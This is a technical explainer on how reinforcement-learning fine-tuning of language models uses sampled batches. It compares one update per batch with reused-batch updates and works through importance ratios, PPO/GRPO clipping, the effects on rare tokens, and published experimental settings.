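# Strict on-policy versus reused-batch updates in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

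## How reinforcement learning fine-tuning uses a batch of samples

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a stage of training that comes after a language model has learned to predict text. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a procedure scores each answer, and an optimizer changes the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers first used the method to bring models closer to human preferences in tasks such as summarizing and following instructions. More recently, they have used it for mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer.

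Generating and scoring answers takes a lot of compute, so developers must decide how many optimizer steps to take on each batch. In a strict on-policy update, they take a single step on the whole batch, discard the batch, and sample new answers from the changed model. The "policy" is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. In a reused-batch update, they take several steps on the same batch before sampling again, so from the second step on, the model learns from answers that a slightly older version of itself generated. Researchers have compared the two practices on training stability, how long the model keeps exploring, how far it drifts from its starting point, and how varied its output remains.

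### One training iteration

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup for training models on mathematics and code, and its round numbers make it a convenient example. The basic experiment starts from a model with seven billion weights that already writes long chains of reasoning.

Each iteration starts with prompts, in this case 64 problems. In preference training, the prompts are ordinary requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, lists 31,144 training prompts for this stage. Half of them are 62 tokens or shorter (a token is a word or a piece of one).

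The model then answers every prompt several times. It generates each answer one token at a time, drawing each token at random from its probability distribution. Each finished answer is called a rollout. He and colleagues sample 16 rollouts per problem, so one batch holds 1,024 rollouts. Their context length of 16,000 tokens leaves room for long reasoning. The training program stores the rollouts along with the probability the model gave each token when generating it. Those probabilities belong to the behaviour policy, the version of the model that generated the batch.

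Next comes the reward. For a mathematics problem, a rule-based checker looks at the answer and returns 1 or 0. No such checker exists for a summary or a chat reply, so a second neural network, the reward model, stands in for human judgement. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built one for summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers saw two summaries of the same post and picked the better one. The reward model gives each summary a score r, and its training minimized the loss

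−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ),

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. By the reward model's estimate, then, a summary that scores one point above another has odds of about 2.7 to 1 of winning the comparison. The score covers the whole summary; single tokens get none of their own.

A reward model is reliable only for text that resembles its training data. Preference training therefore usually subtracts a penalty for drift, the distance between the policy and the starting model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the modified reward

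R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ],

with x for the prompt, y for the answer, π for the policy, ρ for the starting model and β for the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues kept this form and set β to 0.05. He and colleagues, who had a checker and no reward model to protect, left the penalty out because it held back test performance in later stages of training.

The trainer then converts rewards into advantages. An advantage is a rollout's reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward for the same prompt. With this baseline, a correct answer to a problem the model always solves has an advantage of zero, because it gives no information about what to change. Finally, the optimizer computes a gradient and updates the weights, raising the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowering it in those with a negative one. The basic run in the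 Skywork report repeated this cycle 2,700 times on 32 GPUs, generating about 2.8 million rollouts.

### Why fresh samples are the default

Training aims to raise the average reward of the policy's own answers,

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ],

where x comes from the prompt set and y from the policy π_θ with weights θ. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, derives the gradient of this quantity in a few lines. For a single prompt the average is a sum over all possible answers, Σ π_θ(y | x) r(x, y). Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so the gradient is Σ ∇π_θ(y | x) r(x, y). Nobody can compute that sum, since the number of possible answers is astronomical. The way out is the identity ∇π = π ∇log π, which brings the probability back as a weight:

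∇J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y | x) r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x) = E[ r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x) ].

The gradient is an average over the policy's answers, so it can be estimated from a batch of sampled answers, called rollouts. The reward does not have to be differentiable, so a yes-or-no checker is enough.

Replacing the reward with an advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline b, reduces noise without changing the expected gradient, provided b does not depend on the answer y. The average of b ∇log π_θ(y | x) over answers sampled from π_θ is b Σ_y ∇π_θ(y | x). This is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1, so their sum has zero gradient.

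Both arguments require the answers to come from π_θ, the policy at its current weights. Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability 0.2, so a batch of 100 rollouts contains about 20 correct answers. One step then raises the probability to 0.3 (real steps are much smaller). Estimating the gradient at the new weights requires a sample with about 30 correct answers, but the old batch still has 20. The trainer can correct for this by weighting each answer by its importance ratio, the new probability divided by the old. The ratio is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for correct answers and 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 for wrong ones, which gives weighted counts of 30 and 70. This correction is much less precise for real answers, which are thousands of tokens long. Without it, further steps on the same batch follow a gradient that doesn't correspond to any particular policy.

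Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) also wrote in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that taking several plain policy gradient steps on the same data, though tempting, is "not well-justified" and in practice often changes the policy destructively.

### REINFORCE, RLOO, PPO and GRPO

Most reinforcement learning work on language models uses one of four algorithms, which differ mainly in how they compute the advantage. We can compare them using 16 rollouts for one problem, of which 4 are correct (reward 1) and 12 are wrong (reward 0).

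REINFORCE (Williams, 1992) is the plain policy gradient with a baseline, which can be as simple as the average reward in the batch. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) samples several rollouts per prompt and subtracts from each rollout's reward the average reward of the others. In the example, a correct rollout gets 1 − 3/15 = 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0 − 4/15 ≈ −0.27. Lambert notes that leaving a rollout out of its own baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. In their standard form, both algorithms make one update per batch.

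PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) also trains a second network, the value function, to predict at every position in an answer how much reward is still to come. If the prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.5 after some token, that token gets a credit of +0.2. The usual method, generalized advantage estimation, adds up these changes from the token onwards and discounts later ones by a factor λ per position; Stiennon and colleagues used λ = 0.95. Each token therefore gets its own advantage, whereas REINFORCE and RLOO give one number to the entire answer. The extra network increases memory use. In *Lecture 4* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert puts the policy, value function, starting model and reward model at about 14 gigabytes each for a seven-billion-weight model, not counting the working memory that training needs. Schulman and colleagues designed PPO to make several updates per batch,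 and they used clipping, a limit on the importance ratio, to restrain those updates.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, drops the value function. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of the group of rollouts for the same prompt, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the example, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct rollout gets +1.73 and a wrong one gets −0.58. These are the RLOO advantages multiplied by a factor that depends on the problem. If only one of 16 answers is correct, its advantage is 3.87 under GRPO and 1.0 under RLOO, so rare successes (and rare failures) have more weight under GRPO. If all 16 rollouts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the policy gradient. GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping,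 and developers run it with one or several updates per batch. Lambert describes one to four gradient steps per batch as common for policy gradient methods in general.

A developer can choose the number of updates per batch with any of the advantage formulas. They can also apply PPO's clipping to RLOO advantages, or use GRPO advantages without clipping. A training run called "PPO" or "GRPO" may not have reused its batches. With one update on the whole batch, the importance ratio is always exactly 1, clipping never activates, and, as Lambert points out, PPO reduces to the plain policy gradient.

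### Counting updates: splitting and repeating

He and colleagues give the number of updates per batch as

updates = (D_R / D_T) × passes,

where D_R is the number of prompts in the rollout batch, D_T is the number of prompts behind each optimizer step, and a pass is one trip through the whole batch. Writing a setting as D_R/D_T/passes, three of theirs come out as follows:

- 64/64/1 gives 64/64 × 1 = 1 update. This is the strict on-policy case.
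- 64/16/1 gives 64/16 × 1 = 4 updates, each on a different quarter of the batch.
- 64/64/4 gives 64/64 × 4 = 4 updates, each on the whole batch.

The settings 64/16/1 (splitting) and 64/64/4 (repeating) give the number of prompts per batch, prompts per gradient step, and passes over the batch. Both take four gradient steps per batch. With 16 rollouts per prompt, splitting averages each step over 256 rollouts and uses every rollout once. The first quarter of the rollouts is fresh when used, and the last quarter is three steps out of date. Repeating uses all 1,024 rollouts in every step, so each rollout is used four times and is three steps out of date by the last. Compared with taking one step on the whole batch, splitting adds almost no computation because each rollout still goes through the training pass once, while repeating takes about four times as much gradient computation.

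An experiment that compares 64/64/1 with 64/16/1 changes both the age of the data and the noise in the gradient, because a step on 256 rollouts has a noisier gradient than a step on 1,024. Repeating passes over the batch keeps the number of rollouts per step the same but adds the risk that the model overfits to particular answers. Both splitting and repeating increase staleness, the distance between the current policy and the behaviour policy. Staleness also depends on the learning rate, so four small steps may leave the policy closer to the behaviour policy than two large ones.

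Some terms in these papers are easy to misread. Some papers count a batch in prompts and others in rollouts, which does not matter as long as the batch and mini-batch sizes use the same unit. Software often splits a mini-batch into smaller pieces to fit it into memory and adds up their gradients before a single optimizer step, so those pieces do not count as updates. "Epoch" can mean a pass over the rollouts or a pass over the prompts. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulation framework for methods that learn from human feedback, reports 2 epochs on each batch of rollouts and 10 full passes over its set of prompts. Only the repeated passes over rollouts are reuse, because the current model writes a new answer each time a prompt comes up again.

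### Published settings

The settings below come from the papers. Where a paper gives the batch and mini-batch sizes, the count is calculated using the rule above.

| Work | Training task | Use of one batch | Updates per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman and colleagues | Simulated robots (MuJoCo) | 10 passes over 2,048 time steps, mini-batches of 64 | 320, assuming one simulator at a time |
| Schulman and colleagues | Humanoid running | 15 passes over 16,384 time steps, mini-batches of 4,096 | 60 |
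| Schulman and colleagues | Humanoid running to moving targets | 15 passes over 65,536 time steps, mini-batches of 4,096 | 240 |
| Schulman and colleagues | Atari games | 3 passes over 1,024 time steps, mini-batches of 256 | 12 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Text style; summaries | 4 passes over 1,024 (style) or 512 (summaries) rollouts, no splitting | 4 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | 4 passes over each batch; batch size 512 or 256 by model size | at least 4 |
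| *AlpacaFarm* | Following instructions | 2 passes over 512 rollouts, mini-batches of 256 | 4 |
| He and colleagues, Math-7B model | Mathematics | 2 optimizer steps per batch | 2 |
| He and colleagues, 7B and 32B models | Mathematics and code | 1 pass, no splitting | 1 |

The top and bottom rows describe very different problems, so the fall from 320 to 1 may not be a trend. The MuJoCo policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units each, which started with random behaviour and learned everything from reward. A pretrained language model is already competent when fine-tuning begins, and a bad step can undo much of what it has learned.

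Four updates per batch of samples is usual in the preference-training papers. *AlpacaFarm* uses both splitting and repeated passes to reach four, while Ziegler and colleagues use only repeated passes. The *AlpacaFarm* settings were tuned for stability and short training times on a limited compute budget. For the Skywork models, He and colleagues experimented with the number of updates. They trained the Math-7B model with two updates per batch before they understood how reuse affects the policy's entropy, then switched to one for the later 7B and 32B models.

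### Why practitioners reuse batches

Generation is slow because each token depends on all the tokens before it, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 runs through the network, one after another. Answers of that length are normal for reasoning models. The model family that the Skywork models start from averages more than 10,000 tokens per answer on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition used as a standard test. If a batch must be complete before training begins, training also has to wait for the longest answer. The gradient step doesn't have to go token by token, because every token is already known and the network can process all positions of an answer in parallel.

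Reusing a batch can reduce the time per update. For example, if generating a batch takes 3 minutes and one training pass over it takes 1 minute, strict on-policy training needs 4 minutes per update. (These figures are invented; the real ratio depends on answer length, hardware and software.) Splitting the batch into four parts and making one update on each gives four updates in the same 4 minutes, or 1 minute per update. Making four passes over the whole batch, with one update per pass, takes 3 + 4 = 7 minutes, or 1.75 minutes per update. These savings are real only if the additional updates are as useful as updates on fresh samples, which this calculation doesn't show.

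Schulman and colleagues had evidence that reusing data helped in their own field. On 49 Atari games, with an equal number of game frames for every method, they compared PPO with A2C, which takes one update per batch, and with ACER, which stores old experience and learns from it again. By average reward over all of training, PPO came first in 30 games, ACER in 18 and A2C in 1. By reward at the end of training, ACER came first in 28, PPO in 19 and A2C again in 1. The two methods that reuse data won nearly all the games on both measures. They also differ from A2C in other ways, so not all of the margin is due to reuse, but the result explains why several passes per batch became part of standard PPO and carried over when researchers began applying PPO to language models.

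Practitioners limit how often they reuse a batch. Lambert gives 2 to 6 passes as a typical range for PPO on language models, and warns that beyond about 6 the policy has moved too far from the one that generated the data. Samples can also become stale without deliberate reuse. Asynchronous systems keep generating answers while the optimizer changes the weights, so a rollout may be out of date before the optimizer first trains on it.

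### What the experiments measure

**Policy entropy** is the average uncertainty of the model's next-token distribution, −Σ p log p over the possible tokens. If the model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, the entropy at that position is 0.69 nats. If it gives one of them 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is 0.06. Entropy collapse, a fall to near zero early in training, directly hurts learning under GRPO. If all 16 rollouts for a problem are near-copies, they tend to earn the same reward, which makes all their advantages zero.

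**KL from the starting model** is the usual measure of drift. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)], which the reward penalty also uses. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a KL of 8 nats on continuations of 24 tokens. A typical continuation was then about 3,000 times as likely under the trained policy as under the starting model, or about 1.4 times per token. Drift differs from staleness because the starting model stays fixed for the whole run, while the behaviour policy is updated with every new batch. A strict on-policy run can therefore drift a long way without using stale data.

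**pass@k** is the share of problems that at least one of k sampled answers solves, and **avg@k** is the mean accuracy over the k answers. A model that always solves half of the problems and never the rest has an avg@8 of 50%, and so does a model that solves every problem half of the time, but the first has a pass@8 of 50% and the second has a pass@8 of 99.6%. The gap between the two measures shows how much a model gains from trying again, so researchers often use pass@k at large k to test whether training has narrowed what the model can do.

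**Self-BLEU** measures how similar a model's answers are to each other. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each answer against the others and averages the results. The average ranges from 0 when the answers share no words to 1 when they are identical, so a higher value means less diversity.

**Repetition rate** measures repetition within a single answer. Definitions vary, but a common one is the share of short word sequences that occurred earlier in the text. "The cat sat the cat sat" contains five pairs of neighbouring words, and two of them repeat earlier pairs, so its repetition rate is 40%. A model can do well on Self-BLEU and badly on this measure if it gets stuck in a different loop in each answer.

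## What changes in the gradient after the first update on a batch

The first optimizer step on a batch follows the plain policy gradient, even if more steps on the same batch follow. By the second step, the policy no longer matches the one that generated the rollouts, so the trainer has to correct for the difference. The exact correction is too noisy for long answers, so PPO and GRPO use a partial correction and clipping. Clipping affects rare tokens much more than common ones.

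### The first update

Write π_old for the behaviour policy and π_θ for the current policy. The importance ratio of the token y_t at position t is

w_t = π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, y_<t),

where y_<t stands for the tokens before it. PPO and GRPO multiply this ratio by the token's advantage A and try to raise the average of the product. The denominator is a stored number, so the gradient of one term is

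∇(w_t A) = A ∇π_θ / π_old = w_t A ∇log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t).

Before the first update, the policy being trained is the same as the policy that generated the batch, so every probability ratio is 1 and the gradient is A ∇log π_θ, as in REINFORCE. This assumes that the generation and training software compute the same probabilities, which is only approximately true. Clipping has no effect yet. Schulman and colleagues note that the clipped and unclipped objectives are equal to first order around the old weights and differ as the policy moves away from them.

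Lambert shows how this simplifies the code for strict on-policy training. A programmer can delete the clipping and use a copy of the current probability, marked as a constant, as the ratio's denominator. The ratio then always equals 1, but its gradient is still ∇log π_θ, so the model learns as before. With only one update per batch, clipping can't limit the size of the step, so developers have to control it in other ways, mainly through the learning rate.

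### The exact correction

From the second step on, the trainer can correct for outdated answers by weighting each one by its importance ratio. This technique, importance sampling, is exact for any quantity f(y) that depends on the answer:

E[ f(y) ] under π_θ = E[ ( π_θ(y | x) / π_old(y | x) ) f(y) ] under π_old.

This holds because the right-hand side is a sum over all answers, each weighted by π_old(y | x), which cancels against the denominator and leaves π_θ(y | x) f(y). Setting f(y) to A(y) ∇log π_θ(y | x) gives the exact policy gradient at the current weights, computed from old rollouts.

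The problem is the size of the weights. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the ratio for a whole answer of T tokens is also a product:

W = w_1 × w_2 × … × w_T.

Suppose an update makes every token of a 1,000-token answer 1% more likely. Each token's ratio is then 1.01, and their product W is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. In a batch of 1,024 rollouts, this one answer would dominate the gradient. If every ratio were 0.99, W would be 0.00004 and the answer would contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Even if every ratio were only 1.001, W would be 2.7.

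Real token ratios lie on both sides of 1 and partly cancel, but their product still varies more as rollouts get longer. For example, if the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation s of 0.02, most ratios are between 0.98 and 1.02. The weighted average over N rollouts of T tokens is then still right on average, but it is only about as precise as an unweighted average over N exp(−T s²) rollouts. For 1,024 rollouts, that is about 690 if each has 1,000 tokens, but only 19, or about 2% of the batch, if each has 10,000.

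GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), a variant of GRPO that Lambert describes, replaces the product of the token ratios with their geometric mean, W^(1/T). An answer with 1,000 ratios of 1.01 then gets a weight of 1.01 instead of 21,000. This weight is stable, but it is no longer the exact correction. Because averages over thousands of tokens vary very little, the default clipping range that Lambert lists for GSPO is only 0.9997 to 1.0004.

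### What the token-level ratio leaves uncorrected

PPO and GRPO weight the gradient term of each token by that token's own ratio. Comparing this with the exact weight shows what they leave out. For the term at position t, the exact weight splits into three parts:

W = ( w_1 … w_(t−1) ) × w_t × ( w_(t+1) … w_T ).

The first part adjusts for how often the current policy would generate the text before position t. The middle part, w_t, adjusts for how often it would choose this token after that text. The last part adjusts for how it would continue, which matters because the reward depends on the finished answer. PPO and GRPO keep only the middle part.

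Suppose a policy starts half of its answers to a problem with algebra and half with trial and error, and gets 40% of the algebra answers right. After a few updates, it starts with algebra 70% of the time and gets 60% of those answers right. Algebra still makes up half of the old batch. The token that begins the algebra has a ratio of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, which corrects at that token for the change in how often the policy chooses algebra. Later tokens in the algebra answers lack this factor, so they have too little weight in the gradient. The gradient for choosing algebra also still reflects the old success rate of 40%.

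These errors are zero when all ratios are 1 and grow as the policy moves. Schulman and colleagues justify this kind of training by showing that the objective with token-level ratios, minus a suitable penalty on the KL divergence between the old and new policies, is a lower bound on the new policy's true performance. Raising the bound far enough therefore guarantees an improvement. The guarantee requires the penalty to use the largest divergence in any situation the policy can be in, which nobody can compute for a language model. TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), PPO's predecessor, limits the average divergence instead. PPO replaces this limit with clipping, which is much simpler to program.

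### The clipped objective

PPO maximizes the average over all tokens of

min( w_t A, clip(w_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ).

The clip function leaves a ratio alone if it is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. Inside the range both terms are equal and the token has its normal gradient, w_t A ∇log π_θ. Outside it there are four cases:

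| Advantage | Ratio | Term that the minimum selects | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above 1 + ε | (1 + ε) A, a constant | None: the token has already become more likely |
| Positive | Below 1 − ε | w_t A | Normal: raises the token's probability |
| Negative | Above 1 + ε | w_t A | Normal: lowers the token's probability |
| Negative | Below 1 − ε | (1 − ε) A, a constant | None: the token has already become less likely |

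A token loses its gradient only if its probability has already moved past the clipping limit in the direction its advantage favours. If the probability has moved the wrong way, perhaps because of updates on other answers, the gradient remains and pushes it back.

Ratios can leave the range despite clipping. All tokens share the same weights, so updates from other tokens can move a token's ratio from 1.2 to 1.5 after its own gradient has disappeared. A single large step can also move a ratio past the limit. In the third row of the table, the gradient grows with the ratio, so a token with a negative advantage that has become five times as likely gets five times the usual push. According to Lambert, the open-source training library verl adds a second limit at a ratio of 3 by default.

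Schulman and colleagues tested how much clipping matters when a batch is reused heavily. They ran each version on seven simulated robot tasks with three random seeds, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With the probability ratio but no clipping, the average was −0.39, worse than random, mainly because of a very bad result on one task. In this setting, then, the ratio alone was not enough to make reuse safe. Clipping with ε = 0.2 scored 0.82, against 0.76 for ε = 0.1 and 0.70 for ε = 0.3. Penalties on the KL divergence, the main alternative, reached at most 0.74. On the task with a one-legged hopping robot, a full round of clipped updates moved the policy only about 0.02 nats of KL from the behaviour policy.

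### Rare tokens and clip-higher

The limits are ratios, so how far a token's probability can move before the token loses its gradient depends on its starting probability. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token with a positive advantage and a starting probability of 0.01 loses its gradient once its probability passes 0.012. A token that starts at 0.9 never reaches the limit, because even a probability of 1 would give a ratio of only 1.11. The same holds for every token that starts above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. In the table, "none" means that the upper limit can never take effect.

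| Probability at generation | Gradient stops above, limit 1.2 | Gradient stops above, limit 1.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.128 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | none |
| 0.9 | none | none |

A model that already prefers one continuation can thus become nearly certain of it within a batch, while a promising but unlikely alternative gains 0.2 percentage points. This lowers entropy. Lambert points out that the affected tokens may include key reasoning steps that initially have a low probability.

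Clip-higher loosens the upper limit but not the lower one. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that introduced the idea to language model training, uses a range of 0.8 to 1.28. The small gains per batch compound because each batch sets the limit relative to the token's new probability. If each batch took a token exactly to its limit, going from 0.01 to 0.5 would take 22 batches with a limit of 1.2 and 16 with a limit of 1.28. In practice it would take longer, since the token has to appear in a good answer before the model can learn from it. The lower limit only affects tokens with a negative advantage, so loosening it too could make rare tokens disappear faster, which would work against the purpose of clip-higher.

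CISPO (Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization) avoids the loss of gradients in another way. It clips the ratio but uses the clipped value only as a weight on the plain policy gradient, so every token still contributes.

### How reuse can narrow exploration

Even without clipping, a reused batch contains less information than several fresh ones. If the model solves a problem with probability 0.1, the chance that a group of four rollouts includes at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. Taking four steps on this group leaves the chance at 34%, because no new answers are sampled. Taking one step on each of four fresh groups uses 16 rollouts and raises the chance to 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%, if the probability of success stays fixed between steps.

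If none of the answers is correct, all advantages under GRPO are zero and four steps teach the model no more about this problem than one would. If one is correct, each of the four steps raises the probability of that answer, including its accidental wording, and lowers the probability of the other three. Fresh groups would also bring in other correct answers. Suppose there are two ways to solve the problem and the model finds each with probability 0.05. A group of four contains both 3% of the time, compared with 31% for 16 fresh rollouts. Repeated steps on a small group therefore tend to strengthen whichever solution came up first.

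These numbers illustrate the mechanism and don't come from an experiment. They favour fresh sampling because the strict on-policy run generates four times as many answers for the same number of optimizer steps. If both runs generated the same number of answers, this calculation would show no advantage for fresh sampling. The calculation also applies only to repeating a batch. If the batch is split instead, any loss of exploration has to come from the age of the rollouts, clipping, or the extra steps.

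### Which tokens dominate as the batch gets older

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), by researchers at Northeastern University in China, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, asks which tokens still contribute to the gradient once clipping has done its work. The analysis starts from how a language model produces probabilities. The network gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. If an update changes the logits by small amounts Δ, the ratio of a token with probability π becomes approximately

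w ≈ 1 + (1 − π) Δ − Σ π_j Δ_j,

where Δ is the change in the token's own logit and the sum runs over all the other tokens (at the usual sampling temperature of 1). For a token with π = 0.9, the factor 1 − π reduces the change to a tenth. For one with π = 0.01, almost all of it goes through. If the changes are random, uncorrelated and equally large on average, the variance of the ratio grows as (1 − π)². How the remaining probability is spread over the other tokens can alter the result by at most a factor of two.

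The approximation treats the changes as random, and it fits well even though rewards drive them in real training. The researchers sorted 54,173 tokens into 20 groups by probability, π, and fitted a curve to the variance of their ratios. The fitted variance was 0.005 × (1 − π)^1.90, with an uncertainty of ± 0.14 on the exponent, which is close to the predicted 2. This curve implies that the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.07 for a token with probability 0.01 and 0.008 for a token with probability 0.9. A ratio limit of 1.2 is therefore about 3 standard deviations from 1 for the rare token and 25 for the common one.

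Rare tokens also push harder to begin with. The derivative of log π with respect to the token's own logit is 1 − π, so a sampled token changes its logit in proportion to

(1 − π) × w × A,

as long as clipping doesn't remove it. On fresh samples this favours rare tokens. As the policy moves away from the samples, their ratios spread out and clipping removes more and more of them, until the common tokens contribute most. The researchers call this a reversal of gradient dominance. They observed it while training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics with GRPO: rare tokens produced much larger gradients when the data were nearly fresh, and common tokens did when the data were older. In a separate run with 16 updates per batch and clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.3, clipping removed 35–50% of tokens with probabilities below 0.4 and 5–15% of those above 0.8. Such rates require ratios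 far more spread out than the fitted curve implies, so the tokens behind the curve were probably much fresher.

The paper also derives a formula for the average push on tokens of a given probability,

(1 − π) × μ(π) × H(τ).

τ is the spread of the log-ratio, μ(π) describes how strongly a token's advantage is associated with its movement, and H combines the spread with the effect of clipping. H grows as τ² at first and eventually falls towards zero. The derivation assumes that the ratios follow a log-normal distribution, that a token's advantage is proportional to how far the token has moved, and that this relation has no noise. The last two assumptions are strong because they imply that every token that has become more likely has a positive advantage. In GRPO, all the tokens of an answer share one advantage, and updates on other answers also change their probabilities. Replacing the log-normal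 distribution with a normal one did not change the general pattern, but the derivation does not cover the noisy case.

The derivation also doesn't prove a reversal in general. It shows that if common tokens dominate at some degree of staleness, the order of the two groups of tokens must reverse at some point. The researchers checked this condition numerically for one representative distribution of token probabilities. The formula doesn't give the number of updates needed to reach the reversal. The measured gradients are better evidence that it happens in practice.

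The paper also compares the directions of the gradients by taking the 128 main directions of two gradients in each layer and averaging the angles between them, where 0° means the same directions and 90° means unrelated ones. The gradient from a single step on all samples and the clipped gradient from reuse were almost the same size, but the average angle between them was 47°. Without clipping, the reused-batch gradient was about 200 times as large as with it, so clipping is as necessary for language models that reuse batches as it was for simulated robots. The paper attributes the change in direction to the tokens that clipping removes, but some of it may come from computing the gradient on smaller groups of samples.

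### Two contradictory studies

The reversal could explain why two results from 2025 seem to contradict each other. Yang and colleagues, in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, took 2 updates per batch and found that training improves when rare tokens have less influence. Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, took 16 and found that training improves when the model learns only from the tokens where it is most uncertain, which are often rare. On this explanation, rare tokens dominate and destabilize training with 2 updates per batch, so reducing their influence helps. With 16, clipping would already remove the most unstable rare tokens and leave useful ones.

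The researchers trained models with both methods at 2 and at 16 updates per batch, which allows a partial test. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks and a smaller, three-billion-weight model's score on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic. AR-Lopti is Yang and colleagues' method, High-Entropy is Wang and colleagues' method, and DAPO treats all tokens alike.

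| Method | Mathematics, 2 updates | Mathematics, 16 updates | Countdown, 2 updates | Countdown, 16 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 38.7 | 36.0 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| AR-Lopti | 33.4 | 26.5 | 65.8 | 57.4 |
| High-Entropy | 35.4 | 35.0 | 70.6 | 73.8 |
| CISPO | 37.9 | 35.5 | 74.3 | 55.1 |
| ACPO | 39.9 | 38.7 | 75.7 | 76.3 |

AR-Lopti loses 7 to 8 points when the number of updates rises from 2 to 16, while High-Entropy holds steady or improves, which fits the explanation. But the methods mostly fail to beat plain DAPO in the settings where they should do well. AR-Lopti is 5 points behind DAPO on mathematics with 2 updates, and High-Entropy is 1 point behind with 16. AR-Lopti slightly outperforms DAPO with 2 updates only on a third task, answering questions about tables. The number of updates per batch seems to determine how much suppressing rare tokens hurts performance, but it is less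 clear whether it also explains the original gains.

CISPO keeps a gradient for every token. In the table, with 2 updates, it performed about as well as DAPO, but its score on Countdown fell by 19 points with 16 updates.

### Adaptive clipping

If ratios vary more for rare tokens, a single range is too tight for them and needlessly loose for common ones. The researchers' own method, ACPO (Adaptive Clip Policy Optimization), sets the range separately for five groups of tokens, with probabilities of 0–0.2, 0.2–0.4 and so on. For each group b it uses

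ε_b = 0.2 + 3 σ_b,

where σ_b is the standard deviation of the ratios in that group, recalculated on every mini-batch. A group with a standard deviation of 0.07 gets a range of 0.59 to 1.41, and one with 0.008 gets a range of about 0.78 to 1.22. In the run with 16 updates per batch, ACPO removed fewer than 20% of the tokens in every group.

ACPO came first or tied for first in 15 of 18 combinations of test and number of updates. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, it scored below DAPO, with 16.8 against 19.7 after 2 updates and 16.4 against 18.0 after 16. Going from 2 to 16 updates lowered the mathematics average by 1.2 points for ACPO and 2.7 for DAPO, so better clipping prevented part of the loss.

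A further experiment suggests that much of the benefit comes from a looser upper limit. When the researchers gave DAPO a fixed upper limit equal to the highest that ACPO used on Countdown, its score with 16 updates rose from 74.4 to 75.9, against 76.3 for ACPO. With 2 updates it rose from 73.3 to 74.7, against 75.7. Separate ranges for each group added between 0.4 and 1.1 points, on one task and one model. The paper reports that most of ACPO's gains on the mathematics tests are statistically significant, but the sample sizes in the significance tests match the number of answers sampled per problem, so those tests don't measure how much the results would change if someone repeated the training. All the models belong to the Qwen2.5 family.

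### Three effects that experiments can confuse

DAPO's fall from 38.7 to 36.0 on mathematics looks like a measurement of what stale data cost. It isn't one, because the two settings differ in other ways. With 2 updates, each batch has 128 problems and each mini-batch 64. With 16 updates, each batch has 256 problems and each mini-batch 16. The model writes 10 answers per problem, so a step averages over 640 rollouts in the first setting and 160 in the second. Both runs go through the problems 15 times with the same learning rate, which means that the second run takes four times as many optimizer steps. At least three things could have lowered the score:

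- **Stale data.** Later steps use rollouts from an older policy, with the errors of the token-level ratio and the clipping described above.
- **Smaller mini-batches.** The noise in a gradient falls with the square root of the number of rollouts, so a step on a quarter of the rollouts is about twice as noisy. This would be true even if every rollout were fresh.
- **More total movement of the weights.** With Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, the size of a step depends mostly on the learning rate and much less on the size of the gradient. Four steps can therefore move the weights up to four times as far as one. If entropy falls faster in such a run, the run may simply be further along.

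The settings an experiment compares determine which of these it can separate. The table uses the notation of He and colleagues (problems per batch/problems per step/passes) and assumes 16 rollouts per problem.

| Comparison | Age of the data | Rollouts per step | Steps per 64 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64/64/1 and 64/16/1 | Differs | 1,024 and 256 | 1 and 4 |
| 64/64/1 and 64/64/4 | Differs | 1,024 in both | 1 and 4 |
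| 64/64/1 and 16/16/1 | Fresh in both | 1,024 and 256 | 1 and 4 |
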